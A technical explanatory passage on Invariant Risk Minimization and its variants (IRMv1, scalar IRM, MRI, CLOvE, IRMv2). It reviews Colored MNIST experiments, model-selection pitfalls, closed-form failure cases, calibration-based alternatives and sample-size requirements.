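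In the plots, the IRMv1 network's curves were closer together than the ERM network's but did not coincide, and they differed most at very high and very low outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that the cause was sample size, since few images have such extreme outputs and a small difference between environments is hard to estimate there. They also noticed that some curves had shapes that a linear classifier on h cannot produce, and suggested that testing against nonlinear classifiers might help.

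### Settings chosen with the test environment

The settings for IRMv1 came from a random search. According to *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a different penalty, the search had 50 trials and ended with 390 units in each hidden layer and a learning rate of 0.0004898536566546834. According to Kamath and colleagues, it selected the settings with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, so it used the test labels. The settings for ERM were arbitrary, so the comparison gave IRMv1 a considerable advantage.

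Network size also seems to matter. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang and colleagues tried wider hidden layers on this task, and nearly all the IRM methods they tested lost accuracy when the layers had more than 390 units.

Two of IRM's four proposers later criticized this kind of selection in general. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a rule for it is incomplete. They compare three rules:

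- Hold out some images from every training environment, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave out one training environment at a time, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the environment left out.
- Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment.

They call the last rule an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. When they use it, they allow only 20 settings per method and no early stopping.

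On Colored MNIST, both legitimate model-selection rules favor color. On held-out training images, a classifier that uses only color scores 85%, while one that reads the digit perfectly scores 75%. When each environment is left out in turn, the color classifier scores 80% on one and 90% on the other, which also averages 85%. Because there are only two training environments, leaving one out also means that each network trains on a single color rate, so IRMv1 has no second environment to compare.

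To measure how much the selection mattered, Kamath and colleagues ran ERM and IRMv1 100 times each, with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original search, and recorded the test loss (again half the squared error). The exact ERM solution of the two-bit version has a test loss of 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best invariant predictor and 0.5 for always outputting 0. IRMv1 did not quite reach the best invariant predictor, but it clearly outperformed ERM across these runs, so its advantage over ERM is not just an artifact of the search.

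They also chose one of the 100 IRMv1 networks without using test data, taking the one with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments at λ = 1,000,000. This network did notably worse on the test environment than always outputting 0. So the random search had produced good networks, but selecting by the training objective did not find them. In 2021 Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

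Newer work still has this problem. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) uses only the training environments to select models on Colored MNIST. With the reversed environment held out, many saved versions of its network had a risk of about 0.35 to 0.42 in training and 0.22 to 0.30 at test. Versions with the same training risk had widely different test risks, so training risk was a poor basis for choosing between them.

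### More than one test environment

A single test at p = 0.9 does not distinguish a network that ignores color from one that predicts the opposite of the label suggested by color. A network that always did the latter would score 15% in training and 90% at test, well above the 75% of a perfect digit classifier.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each method at 19 color rates, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They measured its average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between its best and worst environments. At color rate p, a rule that uses only color has an accuracy of 1 − p, so it averages 50% with a gap of 90 points.

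| Method | Average accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.19% | 90.72 |
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 3.43 |
| IRM-Game | 65.69% | 8.75 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.39% | 0.32 |

By both measures, ERM behaves almost exactly like a rule that uses only color. IRMv1 is less accurate on average than the grayscale network, but its accuracy hardly changes with the color rate. This is stronger evidence of invariance than the original test, because the environments include color rates above and below the training range as well as the reversed one.

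The ranking of methods depends on the rate. At p = 0.9, IRM-Game, a variant with a separate classifier for each environment, ranked first, followed by Fishr and IRMv1. Below 0.4, the order reversed. Papers that compare methods only at 0.9 may therefore rank them differently from papers that use other rates.

Earlier papers had also varied the test rate. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) used rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and reports that IRMv1 and several variants became less accurate as the rate moved away from the training values, while the accuracy of its own method stayed level. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) drew ten rates at random between 0 and 1 and scored each method by its worst accuracy, which comes closest to measuring the out-of-distribution risk.

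### Another way to solve the task

Matching feature distributions within each label would also work on Colored MNIST, because only the mix of colors within a label changes between environments. Among images with label 1, 80% are red in one training environment and 90% in the other, so such a method must drop color but can keep shape. C-DANN, one such method in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, trains a second network to detect differences between environments within a label, and trains the features so that this network fails.

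IRM and matching within labels would give different results if the mix of digits changed between environments, as they do when different breeds of cow dominate in two countries. Arjovsky and colleagues analyze a general case with finitely many inputs, fixed label noise and changing input frequencies. In that case, matching within labels would rule out every useful invariant representation for almost every pair of environments. Colored MNIST holds the digit mix constant, so success on it is not evidence that IRM is better than this kind of matching.

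The task is also unusual among image datasets with several environments. In the other six datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label a given image should have. In Colored MNIST, a red seven has label 1 with probability 0.92, 0.96 or 0.25, depending on the environment.

### Changing the task

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the Colored MNIST construction to see when IRMv1 works. In nearly all the image experiments, they used 256 units in each hidden layer and raised λ from 1 to 10,000 after 100 steps. They averaged the results over ten runs.

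They first varied the difference between the two training color rates, keeping the average at 0.2. If the rates are equal, no method can identify color as the spurious feature from the data. IRMv1 outperformed ERM whenever the rates differed, and it did better than chance once the difference reached 0.05. As the difference grew, IRMv1's test accuracy approached the 70.6% of a grayscale network. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also varies the diversity of the environments in Colored MNIST. Both ERM and IRM improved with greater diversity, and IRM gained more on the group of images with the lowest accuracy.

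Choe and colleagues then made the digit slightly unstable by giving the two training environments different rates of label flips, averaging 0.25. The color rates stayed at 0.2 and 0.1. When the flip rates differed by 0.05, IRMv1 reached 70.4% test accuracy, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. When they differed by 0.1, digit and color were equally unstable and accuracy was close to 50%. At larger differences, accuracy fell toward ERM's level.

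This pattern agrees with the 2019 paper's claim that an approximately invariant relation should lead to an approximately invariant predictor. It also shows that IRMv1 does not inherently favor digits, since the network relied on color once color was the more stable feature.

Adding training environments did not improve test accuracy. With color rates spread between 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy was 70.1% for two environments, 69.6% for three, 68.3% for five and 68.4% for ten. Choe and colleagues suggest that neighboring environments became too similar. The total number of images was also fixed, so with ten environments, each had only 5,000 images.

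Other variants changed the number of classes or the relative strength of the two features:

| Variant | ERM, test | IRMv1, test | Grayscale, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Five classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Two classes, color rates 0.45 and 0.35 | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Two classes, no label flips | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

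With more classes, IRMv1 still outperforms ERM but falls further behind the grayscale network. In the ten-class task, IRMv1's training accuracy was 83.4%. A network that identified every digit correctly and ignored color would score 75%, so the IRMv1 network must have used color, memorized labels, or both. Choe and colleagues used a penalty that sums one squared derivative per class, and they suspect that summing over many classes makes it less effective.

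They also built a text version, PunctuatedSST-2, from movie review sentences labeled positive or negative. They flipped 25% of the labels, then ended most sentences labeled positive with a period and most labeled negative with an exclamation mark, at the same rates as in Colored MNIST. The model averaged the word vectors and passed the result through a small network. With the punctuation reversed, ERM scored 30.4%, IRMv1 61.4% and a model trained without the added punctuation 61.5%.

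Each test set had only about 290 sentences, so the near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Choe and colleagues also picked the settings from 50 candidates by the minimum accuracy over all three test sets, including the reversed one, so their result has the same weakness as the original Colored MNIST experiment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) continues this line of work on text, again with artificial environments that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation.

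In the last two rows of the table, the digit predicts the label better than color does, so the most accurate rule in training follows the digit. Yet with color rates of 0.45 and 0.35, ERM scored only 61.6% at test. Its training accuracy was 81.5%, above the 75% maximum for any rule based on digit and color, so it had again memorized labels. IRMv1 matched the grayscale network.

Without label flips, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM. It needed 10,000 steps instead of 500 and still finished 1.7 points behind ERM, even though ERM had room to improve, at 5.2 points behind the grayscale network. Choe and colleagues suggest that the digit was too strong a signal for the difference in color rates to matter. Another likely reason is that the penalty is close to zero for any network that confidently fits every label, whichever features it uses.

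## What a zero penalty guarantees, and what it does not

A predictor can have zero IRMv1 penalty in every training environment and still not be invariant. Exact invariance requires a condition to hold at every value the predictor can output, while a zero penalty requires only one equation per environment, which combines all these values. This simplification does no harm in an idealized Colored MNIST, but with less label noise it can lead to a predictor that generalizes worse than ERM's.

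### One equation in place of many

Write f for the whole predictor w∘Φ. Under squared loss, f is an invariant predictor exactly when

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X) in every environment

If w is optimal on Φ, it predicts the average label at each feature value. Averaging over all the feature values that lead to the same prediction shows that the average label among inputs with that prediction equals the prediction. Conversely, if this equality holds, we can let Φ be f and w be the identity function, since no function of f predicts better than f itself.

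A zero penalty requires only that

E[(f(X) − Y)·f(X)] = 0 in every environment

The condition on averages implies this one. When cases are grouped by the value of f, the error f − Y averages to zero within each group, so a weighted sum over the groups is also zero. The reverse does not hold, because errors in different groups can cancel.

Kamath and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that every invariant predictor has zero penalty under both squared and logistic loss. Suppose f = w∘Φ is invariant, but some multiple c·f has a lower risk in one environment. Then c·w would be a better classifier than w on the same features in that environment, which contradicts the optimality of w. The risk in every environment is therefore minimized at c = 1, where its gradient with respect to c, and so the penalty, is zero.

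The lemma also shows that testing a linear classifier on several features is no stricter than the scalar test. If w is the best linear classifier on several features, no multiple of w does better, so the predictor passes the scalar test. Conversely, if f passes the scalar test, every linear classifier on the features (f, 0, …, 0) multiplies f by a number, so (1, 0, …, 0) is among the best. Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper gives this result for linear predictors, while Lemma 4 allows any Φ.

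Predictors that have zero penalty but are not invariant are easy to find. Suppose the digit bit X1 matches the label 75% of the time, and the predictor outputs 0.5 when X1 is 1 and 0 when X1 is −1. The output of 0.5 equals the average label when X1 is 1. When X1 is −1, the average label is −0.5, so the output of 0 is wrong, but the penalty multiplies this error by the output and so adds nothing. The risk term still favors the invariant rule 0.5·X1, as Arjovsky and colleagues expected, because that rule has a loss of 0.375, compared with 0.4375 for this predictor.

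### The two-bit environments in closed form

Kamath and colleagues found a case in which the risk term favors the wrong predictor. Each of their two-bit environments has a digit noise α, the probability that the digit bit X1 has the opposite sign from the label Y, and a color noise β, the same probability for the color bit X2. The two kinds of noise are independent, and only β varies between environments. Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper does not cover this family, because a random sign flip is not independent additive noise.

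The problem is symmetric, so we can focus on predictors whose output changes sign when both bits do. With two bits, every such predictor is linear, f = w1·X1 + w2·X2. Kamath and colleagues first found the zero-penalty solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou then sent them a short derivation. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, which are the averages of X1·Y and X2·Y. The average of X1·X2 is ab, so the penalty is zero in an environment when

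w1² + w2² + 2ab·w1·w2 = a·w1 + b·w2

Only b differs between two training environments. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's and dividing by the difference in b leaves

2a·w1·w2 = w2

If w2 = 0, the original equation gives w1 = 0 or w1 = a. These are the zero predictor and the invariant rule. If w2 is not zero, then w1 = 1/(2a). The term 2ab·w1·w2 now equals b·w2 and cancels the last term on the right, which leaves w1² + w2² = 1/2. There are then two more solutions:

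w1 = 1/(2a), w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

They exist only when a² is greater than 1/2, so α must be below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. The original Colored MNIST, the best-known demonstration of IRMv1, has α = 0.25. The expression under the root is then −0.5, so scalar IRM and exact IRM agree among linear rules.

The same formula with a = 0.75 gives the four crossing points in the angle-prediction problem of Huh and Baidya.

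### A wrong rule with zero penalty

Now let α = 0.1, with β = 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other, so the digit is a better predictor than the color in both. The invariant rule is 0.8·X1, but the rule 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 also has zero penalty. When X1 is 1, the second rule predicts 0.956 if the color agrees with the digit and 0.294 if it does not.

| Color noise | Bits | Share of cases | Prediction | Average label | Share × prediction × error |
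|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Agree | 0.74 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.0069 |
| 0.2 | Disagree | 0.26 | 0.294 | 0.385 | −0.0069 |
| 0.25 | Agree | 0.70 | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.0182 |
| 0.25 | Disagree | 0.30 | 0.294 | 0.500 | −0.0182 |

(The predictions and average labels are for X1 = 1.)

The prediction is a little too high when the bits agree and much too low when they disagree. Agreement is more common and comes with larger predictions, so its small errors balance the large ones. Multiplying the predictor by a number cannot correct both errors, because one prediction has to fall and the other has to rise.

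Scalar IRM chooses the solution with the lowest total training loss. (The losses below are half the squared error, as before.)

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM, 0.8·X1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM at β = 0.9, but the predictor they list has a loss of 0.30.)

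Like exact IRM, scalar IRM has a slightly higher training loss than ERM, but it does worse than ERM when the color reverses. At β = 0.9, the labels 1 and −1 are equally common when X1 and X2 are both 1, yet scalar IRM's rule predicts 0.956. When X1 is 1 and X2 is −1, the average label is 0.976, but the rule predicts only 0.294.

Accuracy would not reveal this, because the ERM, exact IRM and scalar IRM predictors all have the same sign as X1, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. Huh and Baidya point out that the same holds for any linear rule with w1 > |w2|, and recommend reporting the risk as well as the accuracy.

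### More environments and larger penalties

For a given predictor, the derivative in the penalty changes linearly with β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues use this in Proposition 5 to prove that any two distinct environments determine which predictors pass the scalar test across the whole family. They prove the same for exact invariance. Adding more environments from the family therefore cannot give the wrong rule a positive penalty.

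Additional training environments can only change the training risk. The wrong rule has a loss of 0.25 − 0.165·b and the invariant rule always has a loss of 0.18, so the wrong rule has the lower loss when β is below about 0.288. (Kamath and colleagues give this threshold as 0.28.) Both losses are linear in β, so only the average β over the training environments matters. Adding a hundred environments with β below 0.28 would change nothing. Adding one at β = 0.9 to those at 0.2 and 0.25 would raise the average to 0.45, and scalar IRM would select the invariant rule. It would select the solution with a negative weight on color if the average rose above about 0.71.

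The closed form also shows how common this failure is among two-bit problems. The wrong rule has the lower training loss whenever the average b is greater than a·√(2a² − 1). In terms of the noise rates:

| Digit noise α | Scalar IRM is wrong if the average β is below |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 |

For small α, the limit is about 3α. The failure therefore occurs only when the color signal is not much noisier than the digit, and it disappears when the digit determines the label exactly.

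Increasing λ makes the solution worse in this example, because it moves it from ERM toward scalar IRM, which puts more weight on color. At α = 0.1, with training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25, the weight on color is 0.25 for ERM, about 0.27 at λ = 1,000, 0.32 at λ = 10,000 and 0.33 in the limit.

No choice of λ leads to the invariant rule here, because the wrong rule has lower risk and both rules have zero penalty. Chen and colleagues make this point in their work on PAIR and prove that PAIR's third objective, the variance of the risk across environments, recovers the invariant predictors in the two-bit environments. Among linear rules, this works because the wrong rule's risk changes with β, while the invariant rule's risk does not.

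Requiring a penalty of exactly zero can also be too strict when data are finite. Kamath and colleagues simulated sampling error by changing the noise rates of three environments by at most 0.005. With the exact rates of α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, scalar IRM finds the invariant rule. With the altered rates, it finds only the zero predictor. At small λ, IRMv1 gave similar results for both sets of rates, but with the altered rates it switched abruptly to the zero predictor once λ was large enough.

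### Logistic loss and neural networks

The failure also occurs with logistic loss, but over a narrower range of α. Kamath and colleagues report it for every α below 0.077, although the equations have extra linear solutions up to about 0.083. In their example, α = 0.05 and the two environments have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The invariant rule assigns probability 0.95 to the label indicated by the digit. The wrong rule assigns that label 0.993 when the color agrees with the digit and 0.712 when it does not. The corresponding true probabilities are 0.994 and 0.679 for β = 0.1, and 0.987 and 0.826 for β = 0.2.

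To see whether the failure affects neural networks, Kamath and colleagues repeated their 100 squared-loss runs of ERM and IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, this time with the noise rates of the α = 0.1 example. The two methods had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 should do worse according to the theory. For each method, the network with the lowest training objective did about as well on the test environment as one that always outputs 0. IRMv1 therefore lost the clear advantage it had over ERM on the original task.

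The failure may have been milder than in theory for several reasons. The network classifies digits imperfectly, and training estimates the penalty from a sample and may not reach the minimum of the objective. Digit and color also enter the network together, as pixels in two channels. Kamath and colleagues therefore tried a network with two separate branches, one for the gray image and one for its overall color, which join only near the output. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible with this network, and clearest when they swapped the roles of the features, so that color was stable and the digit was spurious. With logistic loss, the failure was generally harder to see.

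### Why the restriction loses invariance

According to Huh and Baidya, the problem arises because IRM never compares the environments directly. Under exact IRM, the average of Y given the prediction o matches across environments only because it must equal o in each one.

With a scalar classifier, the only remaining condition is E[o·Y] = E[o²]. The right-hand side depends on the environment, so the condition does not require anything to match between environments. For the wrong rule at α = 0.1, both sides equal 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other. The penalty is therefore zero in both, even though the relation between prediction and label differs between them.

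They extend the argument to any limited set of test functions and conclude that no meaningful invariance remains once the classifier is restricted. This conclusion is too strong, because a few extra functions can be enough in a small problem. A linear rule on two bits has at most two different nonzero output sizes. If its errors average zero when weighted by the output o and also by o³, errors at one size cannot cancel errors at the other, so adding the second test would reject the wrong rule.

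Their alternative, MRI, imposes a condition between environments instead. Whereas IRM considers small changes to the prediction, MRI considers small changes to the label and requires their effect on the risk to be the same everywhere. For squared and cross-entropy loss, this means that the average prediction among cases with a given label must not change:

E[f(X) | Y = y] is the same in every environment

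This is a weaker form of matching feature distributions within each label, since only the averages have to match. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[f(X)·Y] be the same in every environment. In the two-bit problem, this quantity is a·w1 + b·w2. Since b changes between environments, w2 must be 0, and minimizing the risk then gives the invariant rule w1 = a. The constraint is linear, so there are no separate solutions where gradient descent could get stuck.

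Huh and Baidya prove a similar result for linear problems with several spurious features. The result requires more training environments than spurious features, and the correlations between those features and the label must vary enough across environments. The stable part of the prediction contributes the same amount to E[f(X)·Y] in every environment, so the spurious part must do the same to keep the total constant. With enough variation, this is possible only if all the spurious weights are zero.

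MRI-v1 requires the frequencies of the labels and of the stable features to stay the same across environments. The three-variable problem violates this requirement. For the rule a1·X1 + a2·X2, the quantity E[f(X)·Y] is s·(a1 + 2·a2), which is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if a1 = −2·a2. Such a rule is uncorrelated with Y, so the best such rule always predicts 0. MRI-v1 would therefore rule out the causal rule in the problem that motivated IRM.

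Huh and Baidya also compared the methods on a version of Colored MNIST with cross-entropy loss and 10% digit noise. Color predicts the label correctly 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. They enforced the constraints with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a moderate penalty with a correction term that grows while a constraint is violated.

| Method | Test loss | Test accuracy |
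|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1 | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1 | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM with uninformative color | 0.24 | 94% |

IRMv1 and MRI-v1 are almost equally accurate, but IRMv1 has a much higher loss, so its confidence still depends on color. The digit noise is just above the logistic cutoff, so a wrong linear rule with exactly zero penalty cannot explain the difference in loss, though a small remaining penalty might. With an ordinary penalty instead of the augmented Lagrangian, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69, the same as a network that gives both labels equal probability.

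### Calibration in every environment

In binary classification with labels 0 and 1, where f(X) is the predicted probability of label 1, the condition E[Y | f(X)] = f(X) means that f is calibrated. For example, 90% of the cases to which f assigns a probability of 0.9 have label 1. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes calibration in every training environment as a way to achieve invariance.

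In their example, a classifier assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital but 95% at another. The same output means different things at the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on an unstable feature. Their Lemma 1 states that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, a single function applied to its outputs can calibrate it in every environment without increasing its squared error.

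A constant prediction can be calibrated too, so the method, like IRMv1, minimizes the risk plus a penalty. The penalty, CLOvE, starts from each example's confidence r, which is the larger of the two predicted class probabilities. Let c be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. For every pair of examples i and j from the same environment, the penalty includes the term

(c_i − r_i)·(c_j − r_j)·k(r_i, r_j)

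where k is largest when the two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Weighting pairs in this way stops overconfidence at one level from canceling underconfidence at another. The penalty is zero only if confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level. Some cancellation remains possible between examples with opposite predicted labels and equal confidence.

In the two-bit problem, the only symmetric predictors with zero CLOvE penalty in both environments are the invariant rule and the constant one, so the penalty rules out the wrong rule. In the logistic example, when the digit was the stable feature, networks made errors in reading it about as often as its 5% noise, which made the invariant rule hard to find. Wald and colleagues also trained networks with the roles swapped, so that color had 5% noise everywhere and the digit had 10% and 20%. In the test environment of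 this version, the expected loss is 0.20 for the invariant rule and 0.52 for the wrong rule. Among 100 IRMv1 networks, the one with the lowest training objective had a test loss close to that of the wrong rule. The CLOvE network selected the same way had a test loss close to that of the invariant rule.

Calibration may also help to choose between trained models. Wald and colleagues trained 100 Colored MNIST networks with each of ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, then measured calibration error on held-out data from the training environments. Calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

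Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, use calibration to compare IRMv1 with its variants. They compute a calibration error for each environment by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On Colored MNIST, a larger λ improved IRMv1's calibration in the test environment. This is the opposite of the two-bit failure, but the digit noise is 25%, well outside the range where that failure occurs.

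They then tested the methods on three other image datasets, stopping training early so that the methods had similar test accuracy. The variance of the calibration error across environments averaged 31.1 for IRMv1 and 13.4 for ERM, so IRMv1 was less consistent than ERM. The variance averaged 9.4 for IB-IRM, which also penalizes the variance of the features, and 9.2 for IRM-Game.

Equal calibration errors do not establish invariance, however, so the measure is better at detecting a failure of invariance than at confirming success. In the hospital example, the classifier is off by 0.05 at both hospitals but in opposite directions, and the variance is still zero. Yoshida and Naganuma assume that models are overconfident everywhere, which excludes this case. Even then, the errors could occur at different confidence levels in different environments.

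### A failure on graph data

Some data form a network, such as papers linked by citations, and the task is to label each node. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, prove that IRMv1 can fail on such data even when it can succeed on a version of the same problem without links. Let A be a matrix that combines each node's value with those of its neighbors, so that applying it k times reaches nodes up to k links away. Their model is

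Y = A^k·X1 + noise

X2 = A^m·Y + noise + a shift that depends on the environment

X1 is the stable feature and X2 the spurious one. Without links, the equations reduce to Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise + shift, and IRMv1 can learn to use only X1.

With links, the model also has to learn how far to look. Suppose it ignores X2, combines X1 over s links and multiplies the result by θ. Apart from θ = 0, the penalty is zero only if

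θ = (A^k·X1)·(A^s·X1) / ‖A^s·X1‖²

If s = k, this gives θ = 1 in every environment. Otherwise, the required θ depends on each environment's links and features, and in general no single value works for every environment. So the network must learn the right distance as well as the right feature. Wang and colleagues prove that the IRMv1 objective does not determine the network's weights uniquely and that some of its solutions use X2.

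The theorem shows that such solutions exist, not that training will find them. The experiments are consistent with the theorem. On four benchmark datasets, IRMv1 averaged 57.6% and 59.5% under two kinds of shift, compared with 57.7% and 59.6% for ERM. On a small artificial dataset, IRMv1 did slightly better than ERM, with 34.9% compared with 33.6%. Wang and colleagues' alternative, CIA, which makes the representations of nodes with the same label similar across environments, reached 59.7% and 60.9% on the benchmarks and 37.0% on the artificial data.

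## Why a small penalty is weak evidence

In practice, training never brings the penalty to exactly zero, but ends with a small value computed from a finite sample. This is weak evidence that the predictor is nearly invariant, because small features and memorized training labels also make the penalty small. Sampling error gives even the right predictor a penalty above zero.

### The size of the features

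Under squared loss, the best multiplier for a predictor f in environment e is w^e = E[f·Y]/E[f²]. Using this multiplier instead of 1 would lower the risk by E[f²]·(1 − w^e)². The derivative of the risk at w = 1 is 2·E[f²]·(1 − w^e), so

squared gradient = 4·E[f²] × (risk that rescaling f would save)

The penalty therefore depends on both the error in the predictor's scale and the size of its outputs. For the pooled ERM rule in the three-variable problem, rescaling would lower the risk at s = 10 by only 0.0044, from 0.918. The squared gradient is still 0.343 because E[f²] is 19.7.

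With several features, the penalty can be tiny even when another classifier would have a much lower risk. The example that motivates the normal-equation penalty has features X1 and c·X2 and the classifier w = (1, 0). That penalty is c²s², or 0.0001 when s = 10 and c = 0.001. The best linear classifier on these features has a risk of 0.91, compared with 10 for w, because it can still use X2 by applying a large coefficient to undo the factor of 0.001.

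Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (2021), explain such cases with the Gram matrix G = E[Φ Φᵀ], which records the average products of the features. Its eigenvalues measure how large the features are in different directions. Let the excess risk be the risk of w minus the risk of the best linear classifier on the same features. Then

4·g_min × excess risk ≤ squared gradient ≤ 4·g_max × excess risk

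where g_min and g_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. With a single feature, both equal E[f²], which gives the identity above. In the example with c = 0.001, g_min is about 0.000011. A squared gradient of 0.0004 (four times the normal-equation penalty) is therefore compatible with an excess risk of about 9.1, which is the actual value here.

### A feature that appears only in new environments

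Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski constructed a nonlinear example in which the IRMv1 penalty can be arbitrarily small even though the predictor relies on spurious features. The label is −1 or 1, and the features are Gaussian with means that depend on the label. The means of the spurious features also change between environments. The representation always keeps the stable features, but it replaces the spurious ones with zeros whenever they lie near one of their means from the training environments.

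During training, the predictor almost never uses the spurious features. Suppose there are 100 of them, and "near" means that their squared distance from a center is at most twice its average. The probability that they are not near any center is then at most e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004, and the penalty shrinks at least as fast as the square of this probability. In an environment whose centers are far from the training centers, the predictor uses the spurious features almost every time and does no better than ERM.

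Kamath and colleagues point out that the example requires training environments that barely overlap. It also requires a function that jumps at the edge of the region where the training data lie, and it is hard to verify whether neural networks learn anything similar. Khezeli and colleagues show that the problem again lies in the Gram matrix, because the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue grows at least in inverse proportion to the probability of falling outside that region.

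### Penalizing the excess risk

Their remedy, IRMv2, uses the excess risk itself as the penalty. If w^e is the best linear classifier in environment e, the penalty is

R^e(w∘Φ) − R^e(w^e∘Φ) = ‖G^(1/2)·(w − w^e)‖²

This is in the same units as the risk, and an invertible rescaling of the features doesn't change it. IRMv2 also drops the dummy classifier. For each Φ, it uses the w that minimizes the total of risk and penalty, which is ordinary least squares on the pooled data for any λ. Each training step therefore fits a least-squares classifier in every environment before changing Φ. The formulas hold only for squared loss.

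Removing the dependence on scale makes the penalty harder to minimize by gradient descent. In the example with features X1 and c·X2 and the classifier w = (1, 0), the new penalty is 9.1 for every nonzero c and 0 at c = 0. Shrinking the feature no longer makes the penalty small, but the gradient with respect to c is zero wherever c is nonzero, so gradient descent on the penalty doesn't reduce c. Replacing w with the pooled classifier doesn't help, because a linear classifier can undo any nonzero c.

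The test results are mixed. On Colored MNIST, IRMv2 was less accurate than IRMv1 under all three rules for choosing the settings. (The accuracies are averages over three runs of the task, each with a different environment held out.)

| Rule for choosing the settings | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training images | 51.7% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Leaving out one training environment | 30.2% | 46.9% | 18.8% |
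| Test environment | 52.4% | 69.6% | 54.4% |

Khezeli and colleagues also tested IRMv2 on the linear problems of Aubin and colleagues. In the regression problem, IRMv2 had a lower error than IRMv1 in one environment (0.06 compared with 0.11) and higher errors in the other two. In the classification problem modeled on cows and camels, IRMv2 had error rates of 45%, 35% and 23%, while every other method stayed close to chance. This result is hard to interpret because the oracle, which trains on data without the spurious correlation, performed too badly to serve as a standard of comparison. Its error rates were 42%, 50% and 42%, whereas Aubin and colleagues' oracle made no errors on this problem.

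### Exact invariance on a finite sample

When Kamath and colleagues simulated sampling error in the two-bit environments, the zero predictor was the only solution of scalar IRM. They changed the digit noise rate from 0.25 to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 in the three environments. The best multipliers for the digit bit X1 are then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single multiplier is optimal in all three. A rule that also uses the color bit has two coefficients but must satisfy three equations, and in general only the zero predictor satisfies them all.

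Real samples routinely deviate this much. With 7,500 examples, the standard error of a 25% noise rate is 0.005. More data make the violations smaller but almost never remove them.

IRMv1 tolerates small violations if λ is moderate. With half the squared error as the loss, the rule 0.5·X1 has a total risk of 1.126 and a total penalty of 0.000051 in the altered environments. The zero predictor has a total risk of 1.5 and no penalty, so its IRMv1 objective is lower only when λ exceeds about 7,300. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing λ at a suitable rate as the sample grows might lead to the scalar IRM solution for the true distributions, but they don't give a rate.

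*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports a regression experiment in which sample size greatly affected IRMv1's test error, even though the model was tiny. The inputs were two causes and two effects of the target, and the effects were much noisier at test time than in training. With 5,000 training examples, IRMv1 had a test error of 2.15, compared with about 28 for ERM and 1 for a model trained only on the causes. With 500 examples, IRMv1's error rose to 13.75, while the error of the model trained only on the causes hardly changed. A linear model with four inputs cannot memorize 500 noisy examples, so the increase is likely due to sampling error.

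### How much data the relaxed constraint needs

Ahuja and colleagues limit the average squared gradient to ε, so they must determine from a sample whether each candidate predictor is within that limit. The number of examples this takes grows as 1/κ², where κ is the gap between ε and the closest candidate's penalty.

For linear problems with causes, effects and hidden common causes, their guarantee of a solution within √ε of the correct coefficients comes with an explicit bound. Suppose there are H candidate predictors, the derivative of the loss with respect to w never exceeds D in size, and the acceptable probability of failure is δ. It is then enough to have

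(16·D⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ)

examples, provided the candidates include the correct predictor. With D = 1, a million candidates, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.01, this is about 2.8 million examples for a distance of at most 0.1. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, so a real problem may need far fewer.
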